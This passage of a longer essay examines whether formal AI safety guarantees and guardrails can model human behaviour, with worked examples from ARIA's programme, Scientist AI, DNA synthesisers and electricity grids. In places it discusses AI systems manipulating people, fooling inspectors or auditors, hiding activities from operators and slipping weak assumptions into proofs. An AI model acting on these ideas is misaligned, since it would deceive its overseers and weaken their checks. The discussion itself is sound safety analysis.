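Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many world models will have to include human behavior. They doubt that anyone can model it both accurately and in a form that people can inspect, because a model that good would amount to a general AI system. They suggest keeping the model readable by making it nondeterministic.

They also accept weaker models for the social parts of a system than for its machinery. Their scale for world models runs from level 0, with no model, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A black-box simulator such as Centaur would be level 1, and causal models that experts have fully audited are level 3. Engineers might reach level 5 for a robot's sensors, but not for social phenomena.

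Mixing levels is sensible, but the weakest part usually determines the guarantee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital robot injures someone if its sensors fail (a one in a million chance) or if a patient does something the model left out (a one in 100 chance). The best available bound on the risk of injury is then slightly worse than one in 100, and better sensors would hardly improve it.

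It is also easy to leave people out of a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a household robot that must not harm anyone, but the world model they list covers home layouts, household tasks and limits on the robot, not what the residents do. Their medical adviser has a model of the human body and of environmental causes of disease, but whether its advice works also depends on whether patients follow it. These are short sketches, though, and the one for self-driving cars does include models of people, along with a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions.

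### The argument from dangerous plans

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if an AI can do that, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. This is their reply to the possible objection that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough.

This is right for some plans. Suppose a plan works only if a particular minister believes a forged letter. The plan is unreliable unless an AI can predict the minister's reaction. If it can, an accurate model of the minister is possible, and a verifier could in principle use one too.

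But many plans don't require such predictions. Suppose one person in 1,000 would give their password to a convincing caller. An AI that calls 10,000 people has a 99.995% chance of getting at least one password, without knowing in advance whose it will be. A verifier that has to prove nobody will give the AI a password needs to know much more about those people than the AI does. An AI can also watch what people do and adjust its plan. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the advantage of intelligence with a chess grandmaster playing a novice. The grandmaster will almost certainly win, but can't predict the novice's moves.

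Even if the dangerous AI has an accurate model of people, that model may be inside a neural network that nobody can interpret. The reply also doesn't cover unplanned harm. For example, an AI that advises millions of savers could start a bank run by giving them all the same reasonable warning.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but not false. They argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. They add that if no model is accurate enough to support a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it any other way. That seems right, but a developer can choose a different specification, as the designers of RSS did when they required only that a car never cause a crash.

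### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also worked on the guaranteed safe AI paper, wants an AI to learn the model of people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain human behavior instead of imitating it. It would have no goals of its own and could act as a guardrail by estimating how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm. A team at the nonprofit LawZero is now building it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say they want it to capture the causes of everything we observe, "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior".

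The system would generate many causal theories, giving more weight to those that explain the data well and less to those that take longer to write down. To answer a question, it would average the theories' predictions according to their weights. For example, if an AI agent proposed changing how a clinic reminds patients to take a drug, the system would average the theories' estimates of the probability of harm, and the guardrail would block the change if the result were above 0.5% (an invented threshold).

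| Theory of how patients react | Weight | Probability of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| They follow the new reminders | 90% | 0.1% |
| They ignore some of them | 9% | 2% |
| They get confused and take double doses | 1% | 50% |

The average is 0.77%, so the guardrail blocks the change. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would have allowed it. This is the main advantage of averaging. It would also help with the two macroeconomic models that agreed under a central bank's old rule, because a system that kept both would report that the effect of a new rule was uncertain.

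The disadvantage is that most of the 0.77% comes from the least likely theory. If that theory's weight were 0.2% instead of 1%, and the other 0.8% went to the first theory, the average would be 0.37% and the guardrail would allow the change. The decision therefore depends on how much weight to give a reaction that hardly anyone has observed.

The system may also fail to find the right theory. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and accept that it could miss some. They would start by giving the system all existing scientific theories. That should help a lot in chemistry, but less in macroeconomics, where existing theories failed to predict most recessions. They show that the system's probabilities would approach the right ones as computing power increased. With limited computing power, they would estimate the remaining error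 and make the guardrail stricter to allow for it. But more computing power can't make up for missing data. So far, researchers have tried these methods only on small, specialized theories.

Bengio and colleagues expect that the system will need relatively little data, because the rules that govern something are often much simpler than their consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large neural network. Physical laws are similarly short. Nobody has found comparably short rules for people, and the Fragile Families interviews didn't yield a short list of useful extra questions.

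### Forecasts by a Scientist AI

A Scientist AI rewarded in training for accurate forecasts might also learn to influence people so that its forecasts come true. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking it about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. In the invented election with the smooth bandwagon effect, it would then forecast 48%, a forecast that is correct only if nobody publishes it.

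Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask the system what would happen if it gave a particular answer, and repeat the question for many possible answers. For the election, this gives the function R, which a pollster could use to find the forecast that comes true. During training, the system would never learn which real outcomes its answers had led to, so it couldn't learn to prefer some outcomes over others.

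They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure accurate answers to these hypothetical questions. The available data come from published forecasts, but the system has to predict how people would react to different ones. Lucas described the same difficulty in economics.

To prevent misuse, Fornasiere and colleagues would not let the public ask the system how people or other agents will behave. The guardrail still needs these predictions, because the harm an action causes often depends on how people respond to it.

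### Worden's case for modeling the social world

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, agrees that a guardrail has to model people and institutions, because an AI's actions can harm them as easily as they can damage physical things, but he is less confident that anyone knows how. A good physical theory has clear limits, explains a large amount of data with few assumptions, and makes predictions. In his view, social theories generally meet none of these criteria, so modeling the social world will require advances in science.

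One of his examples is that people instinctively attribute thoughts and feelings to anything that can hold a conversation. A guardrail for a chatbot would therefore have to predict what users believe the chatbot thinks of them. People are bad at guessing one another's opinions, and an AI system may know little about the person it is talking to.

Worden's criticism is fair when applied to recession forecasts, but it is too broad. Vickrey's theorem about auctions has precise conditions, and the light-curtain standard excludes running and jumping. In both cases, it is hard to show that real people will stay within the conditions.

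He also considers a more optimistic possibility, that a modest social theory can give a wide range of outcomes instead of a single prediction, and a guardrail can take the whole range into account. The guardrail would then have to block more actions, including many harmless ones.

Worden disagrees with Bengio about how to build the model. He wants conventional software, because he thinks nobody can prove general properties of a large neural network. LawZero's plan relies on neural networks both to propose theories and to estimate probabilities. Worden accepts that a neural network could suggest a proof or a calculation if ordinary software then checked it. But the check would show only that a conclusion follows from a theory of human behavior, not whether the theory is correct.

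### ARIA's first criteria

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put some of these ideas into practice through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the original plan, which was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another AI's actions against a world model and a safety specification. One strand would develop tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would do the machine learning, and a third would try the results in real applications.

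Dalrymple wanted applications that were "known in principle", meaning experts broadly agreed on how they worked and could measure what mattered. They also had to be "predictable in principle", so that tiny differences in starting conditions would not make the forecast useless. The difficulty should come from the number of components or the amount of computation. Yet his list of possible applications included several that depend heavily on people.

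Epidemics are the most doubtful candidate for modeling. Biologists understand infection fairly well, but the public's reaction is hard to predict, and small errors in the reproduction number quickly lead to large errors in the forecast. Dalrymple was especially interested in epidemics under different interventions, where the result depends most on whether people cooperate.

Supply chains meet the criteria better, at least for trucks and warehouses. Demand is harder to model because forecasts can change it. Suppose 100 pharmacies each order 10 boxes of a drug a week, and a forecast predicts a shortage. If each pharmacy orders 20 boxes to be safe, demand doubles and the shortage occurs, although patients need no more of the drug than before.

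Clinical trials are the most promising of the three because they follow a written procedure, much like flying an aircraft. Patients still skip doses and drop out, but researchers can record this as it happens.

Dalrymple also required either unbiased data or a plan for dealing with bias. He warned that a model of crime or social outcomes could contain hidden bias even if anyone could read the model. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police patrol one twice as much and record twice as many offenses there. A model fitted to the records would recommend even more patrols in that district, and those patrols would record more offenses. A verifier could prove that the patrols followed the model's recommendations exactly, but the proof would not reveal the bias.

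His example of a safety specification limits the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Checking this requires knowing what people would do both with the AI and without it, but only one of these can happen. If the verifier used a baseline like the one in Imperial's epidemic model, where people never become more cautious of their own accord, it would overestimate how many people would have been harmed anyway and so attribute too few injuries to the AI.

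### Predicting how AI developers would react

The programme's own strategy depended on how people would behave. Dalrymple used a simple game to represent the countries and companies developing AI. He argued that they might agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative safety guarantees if they believed that the necessary research would take less than 15 years and that AI with guarantees would meanwhile provide more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Cooperation would then be an equilibrium, and a successful programme could help persuade them that both conditions held.

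By May 2026, Dalrymple's successor, Nora Ammann, thought international agreement was less likely to come in time, as she wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis for the programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had also disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple's game describes what would happen if the players held certain beliefs, so these developments don't refute it. Like the pandemic scenarios, the game could not show whether its conditions would be met.

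### The turn to cybersecurity

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand, for which it had set aside £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been better than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would soon arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA moved the money to the tools for modeling and proof.

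He also wanted results sooner because he expected AI to change society sooner, and information technology projects get feedback faster than others. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In 2026, ARIA dropped its planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application.

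ARIA attributes these decisions to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cybersecurity. It doesn't mention any difficulty in modeling people, so the change is not evidence that ARIA tried to model them and failed. However, because of the change, the programme will produce less evidence about whether people can be modeled.

Cybersecurity also involves people, but it allows a much simpler model of them. In its call for proposals on the *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA asks for computer-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A threat model describes what an attacker can do. For a firewall, it can allow the attacker to send any sequence of bytes, so the proof doesn't need to predict which one. The attacker's intelligence and motives don't matter, just as the light curtain works whatever the worker intends. But if the attacker persuades an employee to install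 a program behind the firewall, the proof no longer protects the network.

### Consistency instead of correctness

Ammann still includes social systems among the possible applications. She lists epidemiology and macroeconomics, but as scientific modeling to support decisions, not as settings where a certified AI would act by itself. Because the evidence in these fields is mixed and the causes are uncertain, she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

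She doesn't define consistency, but at a minimum it would mean that a model doesn't contradict itself. Suppose an epidemic model assumes that half of all workers stay home during a lockdown, while the economic model linked to it assumes that everyone goes to work. A consistency check would find the conflict. It could also confirm that all the money households spend reaches a seller, that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, and that the code matches the equations. These checks would be valuable, given the trouble researchers had reproducing CovidSim's results.

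A model can be consistent and still be false. The line the economist fitted to the invented Phillips curve data was consistent with those data but wrong about what would happen at 6% inflation. The models that fit the first Covid wave but differed on immunity would also all pass a consistency check, so the check would not show which one to use to plan for a second wave.

A verifier can make better use of consistency with the evidence by keeping every model that fits and requiring a policy to be safe in all of them. In the invented epidemic where people become cautious as deaths rise, suppose the evidence fits any value of k from 0.0005 to 0.001. Weekly deaths then settle between 1,400 and 2,800, so a specification that allows up to 3,000 holds for the whole range. If the true value is 0.0004, deaths settle at 3,500 and the specification fails. Data from the first weeks might not rule out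 that value, because few people have died and nobody has seen how the public reacts when many do.

### What the projects have produced

ARIA's work on applications began with nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team studies pharmaceutical supply chains. It has interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified where AI could help. ARIA says the team is now working with companies to build and test AI systems. This is useful groundwork, since interviews can reveal workarounds that a modeler might miss. However, ARIA has not reported a safety guarantee for a working supply chain.

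None of the 22 projects listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page of funded work has human behavior or social systems in its title. The theory projects are developing languages in which people and AI systems can write world models, specifications and proofs. These languages are supposed to handle both probabilities and nondeterminism, so a modeler could use them to state, for example, that between 1% and 5% of patients will skip a dose, but someone would still have to find out whether that is true.

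The newest projects are all in cybersecurity. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a post from within ARIA, announced £20 million for teams that would work in eight-week sprints.

ARIA has since backed eight projects with £22 million. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has not yet announced results.

### When proofs are cheap

Ammann's thesis starts from the problem that AI can write software much faster than anyone can verify it. AI is now helping to close that gap. Anthropic's proofs for 123 open-source libraries are the kind of work ARIA wanted to make possible.

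AI can improve quickly at writing proofs because a proof checker immediately rejects faulty ones. ARIA points out that such a checker is also harder to cheat than ordinary tests, since a proof has to cover every case. There is no equivalent checker for assumptions about people. In an hour, an AI could write 1,000 models of how patients respond to medical advice, but finding out which are right means watching patients for months, and ruling out a rare harmful reaction would take tens of thousands of trials.

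Making proofs easier to produce could even make the assumptions worse. A press is easier to prove safe if the model assumes hands move at 1.6 meters per second rather than 3.5. If developers reward an AI for completing proofs and also let it write the world model, training will favor assumptions that leave out behavior that makes proofs harder.

Ammann expects people to catch such mistakes. She writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. She wants tools that point out hidden assumptions and let a small team supervise many more AI agents. But the auditors' attention is limited. Suppose AI agents write 1,000 assumptions, 20 of which are wrong, and the auditors catch 90% of the errors, leaving two. If the agents then write 10,000 assumptions with the same error rate, and the hurried auditors catch only 60%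 of the errors, 80 remain.

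## Whether people can be left out: DNA synthesisers, transit plans and the electricity grid

A developer who can't check assumptions about people may be able to avoid making them. *Domain restriction* means limiting a proof, or the system it covers, to settings where the safety property doesn't depend on predicting people. ARIA's firewall is one example. The approach is harder to apply to a machine that makes DNA, an AI that plans a city's public transit, or an electricity grid whose customers react to prices.

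### A DNA synthesizer that needs permission

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes hardware that requires a proof of safety before it does anything dangerous. A computer chip would run only programs that come with a proof that they obey certain rules, and neither a drone nor a DNA synthesizer (a machine that makes DNA to order) would operate without such a proof. Checking a proof takes little computation and doesn't require trusting whoever wrote it, so even a hostile AI could supply one. The paper adds that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

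It is hard to say what a safety proof for a DNA synthesizer should show. Proving that the DNA is harmless would require a model of human biology far beyond anything that exists. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this amounts to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Whether the DNA does harm also depends on what its owner does with it.

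Supporters of the idea reply that a regulator could judge the DNA instead of the machine, and attach a digital signature to each sequence it approves. The machine would make only sequences with a valid signature, and would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. The proof would then cover only electronics and cryptography, and would hold regardless of who the user is or what they want.

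The judgment about biology and intentions now falls to the regulator, whom the proof doesn't cover. Suppose the regulator handles 100,000 requests a year and wrongly approves one in a million (these numbers are invented). Even if no machine malfunctions, the chance of at least one wrong approval each year is almost 10%. The device is still an improvement, because a few trained reviewers who follow a procedure are much easier to model and supervise than everyone who might use a synthesizer.

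Someone also has to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. The press on which a worker lost three fingers had a sensing device too, but the employer had wired it from a wrong diagram.

Tegmark and Omohundro give a simpler example of hardware with a provable property, a lock that opens only with the correct key. They also write that the code meant to prevent an unauthorized launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000 for 15 years. A proof that the lock opened only with the correct code would have been valid throughout that time, even though the code was easy to guess.

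They go further and write that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". This is plausible for the rules of a social system. For example, a device could provably count votes by a fixed procedure and refuse to change a rule without a majority. But that proof would not establish how people will vote.

### An AI that knows little about people

The synthesizer's designers leave people out of the world model. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) suggest leaving people out of the AI's own knowledge. They want researchers to put more effort into AI systems that have no model of how people think or what people approve of.

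Their main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The developers first test it on made-up cities, where its designs look reasonable and it supports them with arguments and statistics. They must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about its inspectors, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also knows what inspectors like, the design may look good only because it was made to please them. For example, if half of an AI's designs are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones, then 90% of the approved designs are good. If the AI learns to make bad designs attractive, so that inspectors approve 60% of them, the share of approved designs that are good falls from 90% to 60% (the numbers are again invented). Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of *independent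 audits*. They compare it to a student preparing for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

Leaving people out doesn't remove the problem entirely. If developers keep revising the AI until a design passes inspection, that design may pass because it happens to fool the inspectors. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker, because it happens once per revision and not every time the AI improves a design.

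Their other main reason is manipulation. An AI that hides its activities has to guess what its operators will overlook, and a good model of human psychology makes that much easier. Programming mistakes may also do less damage when people are left out. A bug that makes an AI pursue the opposite of its goal is likely to do more harm if the goal was human welfare than if it was solving puzzles.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that an AI without human models would be hard to build and to use. Transit is for people, so even a description of the task contains information about them. A developer who can't rely on the AI to work out what people mean has to write down everything that matters, and people usually forget something. Modeling people may also be the best way to do many jobs. Even if such an AI mastered an abstract task such as proving theorems, it wouldn't be obvious how to use that ability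 to make the future better.

Human supervision creates a further difficulty because it teaches the AI about its supervisors. They reveal little about themselves if they grade only results, such as travel times in a simulation. But if they also grade the AI's reasoning to catch dangerous plans early, the AI can learn what they notice and miss. How much this matters depends on the task. An AI that solves physics problems might get most of its information about people from such grades, while one that writes advertisements has to model people anyway.

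The suggestion comes too late for today's leading general-purpose systems, because their developers trained them on human text. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained this way would be much more likely to develop models of people than one trained in an artificial world. The option remains open for specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which doesn't need to know anything about the scientists who use it.

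A verifier may also need the model of people that the AI is supposed to lack. It can check that trains keep a safe braking distance without modelling passengers. But to check for overcrowding, it has to predict how many people will come, and a fast new line may attract people who used to drive. One solution is a gate that closes when 2,000 people are on the platform. The platform is then never overcrowded, however many people arrive, and the proof needs only a model of the gate. But the rest of the crowd waits in the street, where the specification doesn't protect them, and may be late for work.

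### Boundaries instead of values

Dalrymple has proposed a way to choose specifications that need little knowledge of people. He thinks it may be possible to list conditions that rule out a catastrophe without first describing everything people value, an idea he calls the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*. *Safety First*, a post that collects his statements on the subject, gives the example that we can protect someone's hearing without understanding music, by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

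Many of the conditions would protect boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world. Dalrymple wants to define these using *Markov blankets*. A Markov blanket separates an inside from an outside so that, once we know the state of the blanket, learning more about the outside gives us no more information about the inside. An AI that had to protect people's boundaries could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, which come from outside. It probably couldn't prevent deaths from cancer, because cancer develops inside the boundary and treatment would have to cross it.

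The decibel limit resembles the maximum hand speed in the light-curtain calculation. Both describe human bodies with a single number and ignore what people think. This works well for physical injuries but less well for deception. A swindler's phone call reaches the ear at the same harmless volume as a friend's, so a specification that forbids only the swindler's call has to refer to what the listener believes. Surgery crosses the boundary but is acceptable if the patient has agreed to it, so the specification also needs an account of consent.

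Dalrymple meant these conditions to keep people safe only until a better solution arrived. According to *Safety First*, he was optimistic about finding conditions that would work for a few weeks, but relying on them for decades could be risky. A reader commenting on the post suggested also telling the AI to check with people before doing anything a language model predicts they would dislike. This would bring back a model of people, but only as an additional safeguard, since the proven limits would still apply if the language model failed to flag an action.

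### Electricity prices that customers react to

Engineers have good physical models of electricity grids, but they must also account for demand. *Too smart for its own good grid* (2011) explains that customers usually paid a price averaged over three to six months, although the wholesale price changed about every five minutes. Demand affected the wholesale price but did not respond to its rapid changes, so an engineer could treat demand as an outside disturbance, like the weather. Smart meters that pass the current price on to customers make this assumption false.

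In a hypothetical grid, the load falls 40 megawatts (MW) below normal for each penny the price is above normal, and rises by the same amount for each penny below. The next price is set 0.03 pence above normal for each megawatt of load above normal, and likewise below. If the load is 100 MW above normal, the price rises to 3 pence above normal, and the load falls to 120 MW below. The price then drops to 3.6 pence below normal, and the load rises to 144 MW above. Each swing is 40 × 0.03 = 1.2 times as large as the one before, a factor engineers call the *loop gain*. If customers react half as strongly, the loop gain is 0.6 and the swings die out.

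| Price changes so far | Load compared with normal, at 40 MW per penny | At 20 MW per penny |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +100 MW | +100 MW |
| 1 | −120 MW | −60 MW |
| 2 | +144 MW | +36 MW |
| 3 | −173 MW | −22 MW |
| 4 | +207 MW | +13 MW |
| 7 | −358 MW | −3 MW |

Suppose the specification requires the load to stay within 300 MW of normal. A verifier that treats demand as an outside disturbance of at most 100 MW will certify the grid as safe. But if customers change their demand by 40 MW for each penny change in price, the grid violates the specification at the seventh price change.

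A limit on how strongly customers react restores the guarantee. Suppose the verifier can show that each penny moves the load by at most 20 MW, in either direction, and that outside disturbances add or subtract up to 100 MW at each step. The loop gain is then at most 0.6, so if the load is within 250 MW of normal, it will be within 0.6 × 250 + 100 = 250 MW at the next step. A grid that starts within 250 MW of normal stays there, however customers make their decisions. The guarantee weakens quickly as the loop gain approaches one. With a limit of 30 MW per penny, the loop gain is 0.9, and the same argument guarantees only that the load stays within 1,000 MW of normal.

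Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2012), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, proved similar results for a more general market. In the simplest version, the grid operator expects demand in the next period to be the same as in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit. What matters is the *relative price elasticity*. This is the percentage by which demand changes when the price changes by 1%, divided by the corresponding percentage for supply. If its largest value θ is below one, the market is stable, and its volatility is at most

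C / (1 − θ)

where C depends on the size of the outside disturbances.

If θ is above one, this formula gives no useful limit, but the market may still be stable. In one of Roozbehani and colleagues' examples, θ is 2, but a modified measure of elasticity shows that the market is stable because part of the demand does not respond to price. Using a longer record of past demand to predict the next period's demand helped surprisingly little. In simulations, the prediction rules they tried could not stabilize an unstable market from every starting point once θ was above 1.05. These results come from a simplified market without overloaded power lines, and the researchers did not measure how strongly real customers react to price.

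A grid company can also reduce the loop gain without knowing much about its customers. In the invented grid, moving the price by only 0.015 pence per megawatt gives a loop gain of 0.6 even if customers react by 40 MW per penny. But customers then learn less about shortages from the price, and *Too smart for its own good grid* notes that stability would sacrifice some of the efficiency that real-time pricing is supposed to provide. The company still needs an upper limit on how strongly customers react, and technology may raise that limit. Software that controls thousands of batteries and car chargers can respond to a price more strongly than people who have to turn off the dryer by hand.

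### Operators in the Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators, describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. The causes it gives include the conduct of grid operators and power companies, but not customers' reactions to prices.

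Power plants help control voltage by absorbing or supplying *reactive power*, which flows back and forth through the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) says that the company, which operates Spain's grid, had assumed in its usual daily calculations that every power plant would follow the rules. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, operators' calculations that morning showed the grid was "N-1 secure", meaning it could survive the loss of any single component.

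ENTSO-E found that several conventional plants had not absorbed or supplied reactive power as required and faced no financial penalty for this. pv magazine reports that grid operators could not see the shortfall as it happened. Many wind and solar plants did not respond to changes in voltage because they kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output.

Operators' decisions reduced the margin further. According to the Government of Spain (2025), Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten plants to control voltage that day. One was declared unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it for the middle of the day. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that Red Eléctrica scheduled fewer such plants than on any other day in 2025.

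Shortly after noon, power on the grid began to swing back and forth. The operators followed their protocol, which stopped the swings but raised the voltage. They could lower the voltage by connecting *shunt reactors*, equipment that absorbs reactive power, but staff had to do this by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Generators then began to disconnect, some because their protective equipment had the wrong settings. Each disconnection raised the voltage and caused more disconnections. The whole system collapsed about half a minute after the first large disconnection.

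That last half minute was too fast for anyone to intervene, so a physical model could describe it without including people. But whether it happened depended on schedules, settings and incentives. Red Eléctrica blames power companies. The government thinks that Red Eléctrica scheduled too little voltage control, that the scheduled plants didn't provide it, or both. ENTSO-E deliberately assigned no liability in its report. Whoever was to blame, a safety proof that assumed compliance would have relied on a false assumption.

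A check for single failures doesn't cover this kind of error. In an invented example, a grid needs 700 units of voltage control and schedules ten plants that provide 100 each. It still has enough if any three plants break down. But if there is no penalty for ignoring the rule, five plants may ignore it for the same reason, leaving the grid with only 500 units although nothing has broken.

A stronger proof could hold even if any of the plants ignored the rule, but the grid would then need more equipment of its own, such as reactors that switch on automatically. Making compliance more likely would be cheaper. The Spanish government wants stricter checks that companies meet their obligations, and Red Eléctrica has recommended a voltage-control service that includes every type of power plant. ENTSO-E (2026) also wants market rules to respect the physical limits of the grid. But if a proof relies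 on payments or penalties, its world model has to include the companies' incentives, much as an auction designer's model does.

### Whether restricted systems can compete

Software, locks and protective equipment are very useful without any model of people. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification for such purposes but doubts it can replace other work on AI safety. One reason is that showing a world model matches reality takes effort, which Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend directly on asking what could go wrong and why.

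The other reason is competition. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the powerful systems people deploy under their plan will generally not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Hatfield-Dodds thinks ordinary software won't outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If that is right, some developers will keep using machine learning for those tasks, and their systems will need to be made safe some other way.

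Tegmark answers in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that a neural network could do the learning and then write down what it has learned as verified code. He conjectures that more intelligent AI systems will be able to export a larger share of their knowledge this way. Anthropic's proofs for open-source libraries show that AI can verify a large amount of existing software, but that is a different task from writing down what a network has learned. Binz and colleagues turned some of what Centaur had learned into a readable rule, but only for choices between two products. Nobody has done the same for something like a nurse's sense of when a patient is hiding pain.

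Tegmark and Omohundro also propose a more drastic solution. If all powerful hardware ran only verified programs, restricted systems would have no unrestricted competitors. This would work only if governments agreed to a worldwide standard and enforced it, which a proof about a chip cannot guarantee.

Restrictions may also be hard to maintain. Hatfield-Dodds points out that an AI built only to answer questions can end up controlling a robot if someone repeatedly asks it what the robot should do next and sends the robot each answer. The transit AI could end up running the trains in the same way, although its developers had verified it only as a planning tool.

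Restricting one part of a system may be less limiting than restricting all of it. In the invented grid, a neural network could set electricity prices using any model of customers, while a small verified program rejected every price more than 3 pence from normal. If each penny moves the load by at most 40 MW, prices can move it by at most 120 MW. Outside disturbances add at most 100 MW, so the load stays within 220 MW of normal, even though the loop gain is 1.2. The company could still use the best prediction software available. But on a very cold evening, the verified program would reject a price 5 pence above normal even if that price might have prevented a shortage.
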